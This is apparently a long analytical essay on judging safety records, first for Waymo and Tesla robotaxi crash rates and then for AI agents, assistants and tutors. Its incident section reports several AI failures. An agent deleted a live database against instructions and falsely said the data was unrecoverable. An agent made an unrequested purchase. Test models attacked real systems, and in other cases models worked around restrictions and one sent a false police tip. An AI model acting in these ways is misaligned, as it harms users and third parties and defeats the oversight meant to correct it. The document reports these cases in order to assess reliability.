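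The result depends heavily on these judgments. The 736 reports include 372 from driverless Waymo cars, and counting them all would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% more than human drivers. However, the researchers dismissed 308 of the Waymo reports, and 139 of those dismissals would have to be wrong for Waymo to match the human rate. That seems unlikely, because across all companies, police involvement appeared in only 16% of the reports the researchers dismissed, compared with 68% of those they marked "yes". Adding back 16% of Waymo's 308 would still leave its rate about 44% below the human one.

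Waymo's own comparison instead adds an estimate of the human crashes that go unreported. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, each reported one stands for 1 / 0.68, or 1.47, actual crashes. This correction raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which makes Waymo's rate 82% lower than the human rate rather than 74% lower. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities. Waymo does not correct the human rate for airbag crashes, and its own rate for those is also 82% lower.

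Another mistake is to count crashes for one side and crashed vehicles for the other. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company's fleet data count its own crashed vehicles, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad relative to human drivers.

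Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* shows how easily comparisons of crash rates can go wrong. It divides about 800,000 miles by Tesla's 14 reported crashes, which gives one crash per 57,000 miles, and compares this with one minor collision per 229,000 miles for an average driver. But nobody has shown that the two figures count the same kinds of collision, and one of Tesla's 14 was a contact with an SUV at 2 mph. The article also gives a human rate of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, which is roughly the result of dividing total miles driven by the number of crashes instead of the number of vehicles involved in them.

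Neither Waymo nor IIHS excludes crashes that someone else caused. In July 2026, a human driver making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a stationary Waymo car. Waymo had to report a crash with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Counting such crashes is fair as long as the human count includes similar cases. The IIHS researchers judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main cause in 10 of its 64 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. If every human crash has one main cause and involves 1.8 vehicles, the equivalent rate for human drivers is about 2.3 per million miles. By that rough measure, Waymo's cars cause about 91% fewer crashes, although the researchers relied on Waymo's descriptions of the crashes.

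### Driving in the same places

Crash rates vary a lot within a city, so Waymo adjusts the human rate to match where its cars drive. The calculation divides the city into small areas and computes

human benchmark = the sum over areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area) × (human crash rate in the area)

Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the right benchmark for it is 4.8, the average human drivers would have if they drove downtown that often. A fleet with four crashes per million miles would look worse than human drivers without this adjustment and better with it.

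IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers across each whole urban area, without such an adjustment. This is one reason the two comparisons give such different crash rates for human drivers. The table shows injury crashes per million miles.

| | Waymo, through June 2026 | IIHS, 2021 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco: human drivers | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| San Francisco: Waymo's cars | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Austin: human drivers | 3.25 | 1.42 |
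| Austin: Waymo's cars | 0.52 | 0 |
| All locations: human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| All locations: Waymo's cars | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Overall reduction | 82% | 81% |

The human crash rate in Waymo's comparison, 3.77, is 2.5 times the one in the IIHS study. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of 1.47, and location probably accounts for most of the remaining factor of 1.7. Waymo drove 30% of its miles in the San Francisco area, where its benchmark is highest, and those miles account for more than half of the 3.77. The IIHS human average gives that area a weight of only 12%.

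The overall reductions are nearly identical because each method treats minor injuries roughly the same way for Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo counts them for its own cars and estimates the missing ones for human drivers, while IIHS leaves most of them out for both. Even the combination of the two methods least favorable to Waymo, which compares Waymo's rate of 0.67 with the IIHS human rate of 1.49, puts Waymo 55% lower.

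The choice of area matters most in San Francisco. IIHS puts the reduction in injury crashes there at 76%, and Waymo puts it at 90%. The best-known IIHS figure for the city, a 35% reduction, covers all police-reportable crashes, including those that only damaged property. Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco itself during the study, while the IIHS human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding places, so the IIHS benchmark is probably too low for the streets where Waymo drove. If Waymo's San Francisco benchmark were twice as high as it should be, its overall reduction would still be 76%.

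IIHS found that Waymo crashed slightly more often than human drivers in Austin, but Waymo had only two crashes in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. The confidence interval runs from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with an injury-crash rate 84% below its benchmark.

Neither method fully matches the roads that Waymo's cars and human drivers use, and both leave out freeways. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo's cars spent more of their time on slow streets, although the figures are shares of crashes rather than miles. Waymo's adjustment accounts for the district but not for which streets its cars use within it. It also can't account for time of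 day, which may make Waymo look worse, since late-night driving is riskier and people often take taxis at night. To explain the whole difference in injury crashes, Waymo's streets and hours would have to be 5.6 times safer than those of human drivers in the same districts, which is hard to believe.

Driverless cars also sometimes travel empty. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Six of those crashes caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 15 of the 33 with people on board. If the crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as the others, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. Waymo's injury rate would then be about a quarter of the human rate instead of a fifth. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, so the 82% reduction in airbag crashes doesn't depend on cars being empty.

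### Deaths

Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have about six in 271.3 million miles. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* counts three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August 2026. In two, a human driver or rider hit an empty Waymo from behind. One Waymo was stopped in traffic in San Francisco. The other was slowing to turn into a parking lot when a motorcyclist hit it and was fatally injured, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*. In the third, in Dallas in August, a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo doesn't appear to have been at fault in any of them.

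The Dallas death falls outside the 271.3 million miles, so the comparison is two fatal crashes for Waymo against six expected for human drivers. If Waymo's cars had the same rate as human drivers, they would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's expected number runs from 0.2 to 7.2, which includes six, so the difference is encouraging but not statistically significant. Six may also be too high for Waymo's streets, because human drivers do more of their driving on fast roads, where crashes are more often fatal. If the right number were four, cars with the same rate as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes 24% of the time.

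Waymo's count is zero if it includes only deaths that Waymo caused, but the human count must then also exclude deaths where the driver wasn't at fault. If drivers were at fault in half of the six deaths in the human count, the comparison would be zero against three, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 5% chance of causing no deaths. That is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the one-half share is a guess.

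Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test for a difference in deaths. If there had been three deaths after 400 million miles, the difference would barely be statistically significant. Waymo was driving about 50 million miles a quarter in the spring of 2026, so it could reach that distance in early 2027. Until then, the best evidence is indirect. Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The reduction in serious injuries also suggests that Waymo's cars would reduce deaths, though a system could prevent most serious injuries and still have a rare, deadly fault.

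### Tesla's injury-free miles

TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* gives the main figures from a safety report that Tesla published on its own robotaxis in October 2026. Between January 22 and October 18, the cars drove more than 3.1 million miles without a supervisor inside, and Tesla counted no injuries, no deployed airbags and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance.

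With no injury crashes in 3.11 million miles, the rule of three puts the injury crash rate below about 0.96 per million miles at 95% confidence. That is lower than both Tesla's estimate for human drivers, 2.9, and the much stricter IIHS figure for Austin, 1.42. Taken at face value, the record shows fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, but the distance is too short to judge rarer harms. Human drivers would hit an average of about 0.5 pedestrians or cyclists over that distance, so even an average driver would have a clean record more often than not.

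The count of zero is in doubt. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) identifies 24 crashes of fully driverless cars between May and September in Tesla's reports to NHTSA, including one with an injury that needed hospital treatment. The public figures don't explain the conflict with Tesla's report. If there was one injury crash, the upper bound rises from 0.96 to about 1.5 per million miles, and the data no longer show with 95% confidence that the driverless rate is below the IIHS human rate.

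Recent reports can also change. Jalopnik noted that Tesla first reported a crash in July 2025 as property damage only, then changed the report five months later to an injury with hospitalization. Outsiders could learn little from Tesla's early reports because the company withheld its crash descriptions as confidential. Tesla stopped withholding them from its robotaxi reports in May 2026, when Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported on the newly visible descriptions.

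The larger problem is that the 3.11 million miles exclude those driven with a safety monitor on board and those driven by test cars with steering wheels, as AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* points out. This is reasonable in a report on driverless operation, but Tesla decides where and when to remove the monitor, and a sensible company would remove it first where the software performs best. The counted miles would then be easier than the ones the service will have to drive as it grows. Motorhead counted another 19 crashes with a monitor on board, two of which injured someone.

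The service also ran only at certain hours, from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. in early September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*. Tesla later extended those hours in Austin. When someone asked why the service couldn't run even later, Elon Musk said the company was working on not running over pets that are hard to see in the dark, the Los Angeles Times reported. The cars also stayed off highways.

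Applying the rule of three separately to each condition shows how little the record supports outside the easy miles.

| Tesla's driverless miles | Distance | Injury crashes per million miles that a clean record can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.11 million | Up to 0.96 |
| At night | 862,000 | Up to 3.5 |
| In rush hour | 575,000 | Up to 5.2 |
| In rain | 113,000 | Up to 27 |

This record could still have come from a car that has injury crashes nine times as often in rain as Tesla's average human driver does overall. Most of the record is also recent. Tesla announced its first million unsupervised miles on September 3, so about two-thirds of the 3.11 million miles came in the six weeks before the cut-off.

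A person also drives some of these cars by remote control when the software gets stuck. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes five collisions during remote driving, all at 9 mph or less. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote operators take over, so outsiders can't separate the software's record from theirs. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote workers only advise the software, which can reject their advice.

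On December 2, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving. The new total can't replace the 3.11 million in the calculation until Tesla says whether it did and reports the injuries over the same miles.

### Which human driver?

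The average human crash rate includes people who are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at their phones. This average is a sensible benchmark for a regulator deciding whether robotaxis will reduce injuries in a city, because those people are on the road. It is less useful to a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi instead of driving. Courts, too, generally judge a driver against a reasonably careful person, not an average one. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate and say that a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't by itself make a driverless service safe.

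Nobody records how many miles careful people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. But Waymo's injury-crash rate is 18% of its human benchmark, so a driver with half the average rate would still have almost three times as many injury crashes per mile as a Waymo car. To match Waymo, a driver would have to be 5.6 times safer than average. Few could manage that, since even the most careful drivers can't do much about other people running into them. Some surely come closer than the 18% figure suggests, especially on quiet roads.

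Newer cars don't explain much of the difference either. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for human drivers of recent models. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with human taxi and ride-hailing drivers, but says no public data cover those drivers' crashes and miles well enough.

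The same question applies to individual crashes. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a child ran into the road near a school from behind a double-parked SUV. A Waymo car detected a person and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Electrek reported that Waymo said, based on its models, that a human driver would probably have reacted more slowly and hit the child at twice the speed.

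The claim is plausible for a driver who arrives at the same speed. Under hard braking at about 0.8 g, a driver who braked 0.2 seconds later than the Waymo would have hit the child at about 12 mph, and one who braked more than 0.4 seconds later would have done so at the full 17 mph. Human drivers can easily be that much slower than a computer, and doubling the speed of an impact quadruples its energy.

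But a careful driver might not have arrived at 17 mph. If a car brakes equally hard from the same point, then

(impact speed)² = (approach speed)² − a constant

Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph at impact gives a constant of 17² − 6² = 253. Its square root is 15.9, so the Waymo would have stopped just short of the child if it had approached about 1 mph more slowly. A human approaching at 10 mph could have started braking more than 0.4 seconds later than the Waymo and still stopped in time.

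Waymo's claim therefore covers how quickly the car reacted, but its choice of speed several seconds earlier may have mattered more. Many parents would slow to a crawl beside a double-parked SUV outside a school, though many other drivers would pass it faster than 17 mph. The car probably did better than a typical driver would have, but the evidence doesn't show that it did better than a careful one. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating the collision, and it should examine what speed was appropriate.

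### Will the rate last?

Waymo's results have changed little as its mileage has grown. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported reductions of 80% for injury crashes and 91% for serious ones over 127 million miles. In June, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 82% and 94% over 220 million miles. But these figures are cumulative, so a bad recent month might barely change them after years of good driving.

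Subtracting an earlier version of Waymo's table from the current one gives a better test, because it isolates the newer miles. For the nine types of injury crash that both versions list, Waymo originally had 111 crashes against an expected 645, or 83% fewer. In the miles added since, it had 56 against 344, or 84% fewer. The reduction has therefore stayed about the same as the fleet has grown, at least where Waymo already drives. But secondary crashes, in which an earlier collision draws in the Waymo car, rose from 31% of the expected number to 60% in the newer miles, though with only 12 such crashes this could be chance.

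Other evidence of improvement is weaker. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall must come from the June 2025 rule change, which removed many minor incidents from the reports. Teoh and colleagues, who applied the same standard to each year, found a smaller fall, from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024.

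A steady average crash rate can't rule out a new fault in the latest software. Waymo has had about one serious crash per 90 million miles. If an update doubled that rate, the fleet would have about 1.1 serious crashes in the next 50 million miles instead of 0.55, a difference too small to detect from the crash count within three months. The school-bus fault didn't show up in the injury figures either, because it caused no known collision.

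Waymo's record also provides little evidence of how its cars will perform in conditions the record doesn't include. The company is preparing to carry passengers in Denver, where it snows, but the five areas in its comparison have little or no snow. The result doesn't apply to other companies' cars either. Tesla uses different sensors and software, so its passengers have no good reason to rely on Waymo's record.

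### Harms outside the average

A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may contribute to a death without hitting anyone, and these comparisons would not count that death. CBS News' *Waymo riders defend robotaxis as new incidents raise safety questions in Dallas* describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in oncoming traffic and near train tracks. Waymo said that these were controlled stops and that the cars were empty. Such stops affect the crash rate only if they lead to a crash.

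There is no public count of these delays comparable to the crash data. Waymo estimates that its cars prevented 55 serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, or one per 4.9 million miles. To cancel this benefit, blocked ambulances and similar obstructions would have to cause equally serious harm at the same rate, which in mid-2026 meant about once every nine days. That seems unlikely. Still, some of these harms could go unnoticed, because a patient who dies after a delay might have died anyway. A city can reasonably ask for a count even if the cars prevent more harm than they cause.

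More traffic could also reduce the benefit. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so injury crashes would increase only if it drove more than 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile it replaced. Empty trips between passengers are unlikely to add that much. But some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, and their trips add car traffic without replacing any.

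Total injuries can fall while the risk to one group rises. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 90 people in cars and 10 cyclists a year, and a robotaxi fleet doing the same driving would injure 30 people in cars and 15 cyclists. Injuries would fall by more than half, but cyclists would be worse off, and they never agreed to the exchange. A fleet could cause this by braking in ways that protect its passengers but surprise the people around it.

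Waymo's figures show no such increase. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. IIHS found a slightly higher cyclist crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, but the ratio of 1.19 is based on only three crashes and has a confidence interval of 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's newer data are much stronger evidence, with nine cyclist injury crashes where 65 were expected.

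However, the benefits are uneven. Crashes that deployed an airbag in the Waymo were 95% less frequent than in the human benchmark, while crashes that deployed one only in another vehicle were about 56% less frequent, based on the published rates. People behind a Waymo benefit least. IIHS found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, and that 40% reduction could be due to chance.

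A collision in Denver in August 2026 shows why rear-end crashes are hard to judge. One car pushed another into a stopped Waymo. Both human drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no apparent reason, while Waymo said its car was yielding to a pedestrian, Westword reported. Police cited the driver at the back for following too closely. That settles the legal blame, but an engineer would still want to know whether the Waymo could have slowed earlier and given the cars behind more warning.

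## The record of online assistants and agents in use

Outsiders can check Waymo's safety claims because Waymo publishes its mileage and the US road safety regulator requires it to report its crashes. There is no comparable record for AI agents. Nobody has settled what unit should measure their use in place of miles, what counts as a failure, or who must be told about one. A few laws require the largest developers to report the most serious incidents, but no general rule requires anyone to report lesser failures, such as an agent paying the wrong customer.

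Even the company that supplies the model may not know how many tasks its customers' agents attempt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that Anthropic can see the separate requests these agents send to its models, but has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same task.

### What to count

Suppose a shop's agent handles 10,000 refund requests in a month, averaging six minutes and 12 tool calls per request. The agent makes 4,000 payments, and the shop learns that 20 went to the wrong person or were for the wrong amount.

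| Unit | Total for the month | Known wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| Task (one request) | 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Action (one tool call) | 120,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Hour of running time | 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Transaction (one payment) | 4,000 | 1 in 200 |

All four rates describe the same month, and a company that could choose which to advertise would probably pick 1 in 6,000. Updates also affect the rates differently. If a new version splits the work into 24 smaller tool calls, the rate per action halves, although customers are no better off. If it works twice as fast, the rate per hour doubles. The rate per payment leaves out customers whose refunds the agent wrongly refused. Tasks vary in size, and "sort out my inbox" could count as one task or three hundred.

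Another candidate is the human-hour, the time a person would need for the same work. If a clerk would take three minutes per request, the agent did 500 human-hours of work and made one known wrong payment every 25 human-hours. This makes the agent easy to compare with the clerk, but somebody has to estimate the clerk's time. Epoch AI uses a language model to estimate the human effort behind code changes, and acknowledges that it has no true figures to check the estimates against. When METR checked a similar method, the model's estimates were within a factor of two to three of people's, and an error that large could hide the difference between a good agent and a poor clerk.

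Consequential actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to strangers, are probably the closest equivalent to miles driven for judging harm. Each one can hurt somebody, and splitting the work into smaller steps doesn't add to the count. The actions still need to be sorted by size, because a $5 refund and a house deposit each count as one payment.

Even if people agreed on a unit, they could still disagree about what counts as a failure. Two drivers usually agree that their cars touched. But if an agent refunds a customer who missed the refund deadline by a day, the customer sees good service and an auditor sees a breach of policy, while the shop's manager might have made the same exception.

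### How companies use agents

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, then focused on 86 systems that were already in use or being tested with real users. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent runs before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

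In 16 of the 20 interviews, the team had also set the order of the agent's tasks in advance. One agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another investigates faults in a company's computer systems but can only write a report for an engineer. About half of the surveyed systems serve the company's own employees, and the teams said that mistakes there are less serious and experts are close by.

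The developers ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their biggest challenge. Their agents are in use anyway because the companies have restricted what the agents can do. A good record under those restrictions therefore reflects both the agent and the restrictions. If a company lets an agent run for 100 steps instead of ten, or lets it change systems it previously only read, the old record is weak evidence of how the agent will perform.

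Many teams would also struggle to tell whether their agent had become more reliable. Fifteen of the 20 had no set of test tasks with known answers, and relied on user feedback, expert opinion and comparisons between versions. In the insurance case, the team learns of some mistakes only when they cost money or delay a patient's approval.

These percentages are rough. With 60 answers, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points even if the respondents were a random sample, but Pan and colleagues recruited them largely through professional networks and events for agent developers. They also looked for systems that had reached users, so they would have missed most of the agents that companies tried and abandoned. The study ended in November 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then.

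Anthropic has much more data, but only on its own models. It had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, and that the company can't tell real actions from tests. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security exercises.

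The 0.8% figure is a rate per action, and the rate per task could be much higher. An agent that makes 50 calls per task at that rate would average 0.4 irreversible actions per task, so up to two in five tasks could include one. Sampling by call also gives more weight to long tasks. Software engineering makes up nearly half the sample, and a programmer can usually undo an edit to a file, so the share of irreversible actions may be higher among agents that write to customers or move money.

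People are also letting agents work for longer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops, but the longest one in 1,000 stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times people stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. They rely on it heavily, but hours of use don't measure how often that reliance was a mistake.

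### Programmers who thought they were faster

Field experiments avoid part of the problem of counting an assistant's failures, because researchers can instead compare people who have the assistant with similar people who don't.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized experiment that METR ran with 16 programmers. Each worked on a large open-source project they had contributed to for an average of five years. Together they listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and random assignment decided whether they could use AI on nearly all of them. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

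Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut that time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects so well that the AI's suggestions added little to what they knew, and the AI often missed unwritten conventions. Becker and colleagues stress that AI could still speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The tools of early 2025 are also long out of date.

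The difference between what the developers believed and what was measured matters more for trustworthiness than the slowdown does. They were experts working on familiar code, with dozens of hours of experience with AI, and as a group they still thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down. This is another reason to distrust user ratings, since even experienced users can misjudge whether AI is helping them.

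METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 newcomers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considers both estimates unreliable because programmers were often unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join if they had to do half their tasks without it, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation.

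Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on seven tasks and 60% on three others of the same length. The saving across all ten tasks is 21.5%, but if the programmer withholds those three from the experiment, it measures only 5%. METR thinks its figures probably understate the real speed-up for this reason. It is probably right, but nobody measured the missing tasks.

Surveys can reach people who refuse to work without AI, but they rely on those people's impressions. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first experiment had been. An increase over the year is plausible, but the estimate that AI doubled the value of the work is more doubtful.

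### Three tutors, three results

In 2026, researchers reported three randomized trials of AI tutors. Students made a large gain in one and a small gain in another, but got lower grades in the third.

The most successful trial, run by Google and its partner Fab AI, took place in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Their paper *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that half of 48 mathematics classes used the Gemini tutor in two of their four weekly lessons. The teacher introduced the topic and set the opening questions, students worked in pairs with Gemini, and the teacher then led a class discussion. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. An outside organization wrote and ran the tests, which matters when a company evaluates its own product.

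*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students who were behind in mathematics at 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In each school, students in some grades did their daily remedial practice on Khan Academy, an online learning platform where they could open an AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about the gain expected from earlier research on the same platform without AI. Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

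The University of Maryland offered its students a study assistant for one semester. Among 1,353 students taking the same courses, those in sections with access scored 4.12 points lower on a 100-point scale, according to Playtech.ro's *AI la facultate*. Across all 2,379 students, the 2.88-point difference was not statistically significant. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) reports that students with access also used their online course materials much less and may have gone to fewer office hours.

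| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| How students met the tutor | Teachers built lessons around it | A button beside each exercise | An optional tool on the course site |
| Use | 69% spent at least 12 hours with it | 96% tried it, most rarely | 15% tried it |
| Result | Up 0.26 standard deviations | Up 0.06 to 0.08 a year | Down 4.1 points in the same courses |

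The assistant's answers probably don't explain Maryland's result, because only 15% of students used it. To account for a drop of 4.12 points across whole sections, those students would have to have lost about 28 points each on average, nearly three letter grades. Instructors may have taught differently once their students had an assistant, or students may have turned to ChatGPT instead. Chance differences between instructors could also explain the drop, since the university randomly assigned only 30 of them. The trial is a good reason not to expect benefits from simply giving students a tool, but it is much weaker evidence that using the tool makes them learn less.

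The amount of use explains much of the difference between the trials. In Sierra Leone, teachers made the tutor part of the lesson, so students didn't have to decide to ask for help. In the other trials, students had to seek help themselves and usually didn't. Students who wrote to Maryland's assistant mostly wanted answers or explanations, and fewer than 1% of their requests were for feedback on their own work.

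The comparison groups differed too. Tennessee's control classes often used other mathematics software, so the trial measured what Khan Academy and Khanmigo added to an already well-equipped classroom. Control classes in Sierra Leone had ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers. The classes there that used Gemini also had tablets, pair work and planned discussions, and the trial can't separate the effects of these from the AI's. Gains in Sierra Leone were also uneven, and the estimates imply that a student who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06.

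Experiments that give similar students the same model in two forms are better evidence that design matters. Oreopoulos and Low describe one by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided this harm. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports a trial with more than 6,000 students in the same Tennessee district, in which those with AI help got through fewer questions but answered more accurately.

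An assistant's effect on students also depends on their teachers. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students in 55 classes, where each instructor decided how to build AI into the course. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a ten-week trial in Turkey in which researchers gave an assistant to 193 teachers instead of to students. The teachers mostly used it to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. Average achievement didn't change, but students felt less motivated, and students of weaker teachers scored lower on their final exams. The lead researcher, Alp Sungu, suspects that stronger teachers rewrote the AI's drafts while weaker ones used them as they were.

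A claim that an AI tutor works therefore needs to describe the lessons it was used in, just as a claim about a driverless car needs to specify the roads and weather. A school that buys the Sierra Leone tutor but only makes it available on a screen, without building lessons around it, should expect a result closer to the one in Tennessee.

### What single failures reveal

Field experiments measure average effects and can easily miss rare disasters, which usually become known one at a time. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's programming agent when it deleted his company's live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him he couldn't recover the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

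Nothing outside the model enforced Lemkin's instruction. Replit responded by separating the databases its agent uses for development from those that hold live data. Like a cap on refunds, this separation doesn't rely on the model. The agent's false report was arguably as serious as the deletion, because a less persistent user would have given up on data that still existed.

In February 2025, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs. Operator bought a dozen and had them delivered, for $31.43 in all, although Fowler hadn't asked it to buy anything. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, but in this case it didn't. The shopping site already had Fowler's card details, so the confirmation step was the only safeguard against an unwanted purchase.

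Other failures happened before a product reached any customer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The same month, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own security tests and found that three of its models had reached real systems, in incidents going back to April. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software.

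These incidents show how a mistake about an agent's surroundings can turn a harmless exercise into a real attack, and they took up to three months to find. They don't show how Claude treats ordinary customers, because the tests called for attacks and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

In October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described a wider set of cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The tip did little harm because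 it ended up marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police were angrier that Anthropic had taken two months to detect the tip and tell them about it, a delay they called "unacceptable".

The longer a repeating fault goes unnoticed, the more harm it does. If an agent sends one false report a day and nobody notices for two months, it will have sent about 60. Lemkin found his problem at once because his data had disappeared. The false tip caused no such loss in anything Anthropic was monitoring, and most of what agents send to other people causes no visible loss either.

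Anthropic's security tests are a rare case in which outsiders have a total to divide the incidents by, but the rate is still hard to calculate. The Next Web reports that the company scanned 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, or one in about 120 million. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the July review covered more than 141,000 evaluation records. Against that total, four incidents would be one in about 35,000, a rate 3,400 times higher. Neither total is quite right, because a model could reach a real system only in a run with an accidental internet connection. If there were 100 such runs, for example, the rate would be one in 25.

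### The successes and failures nobody reports

Defenders of AI agents object that lists of incidents exaggerate the danger, because a deleted database makes the news while millions of completed tasks go unreported. The usual reply is that many failures go unreported too, so the two omissions might cancel out.

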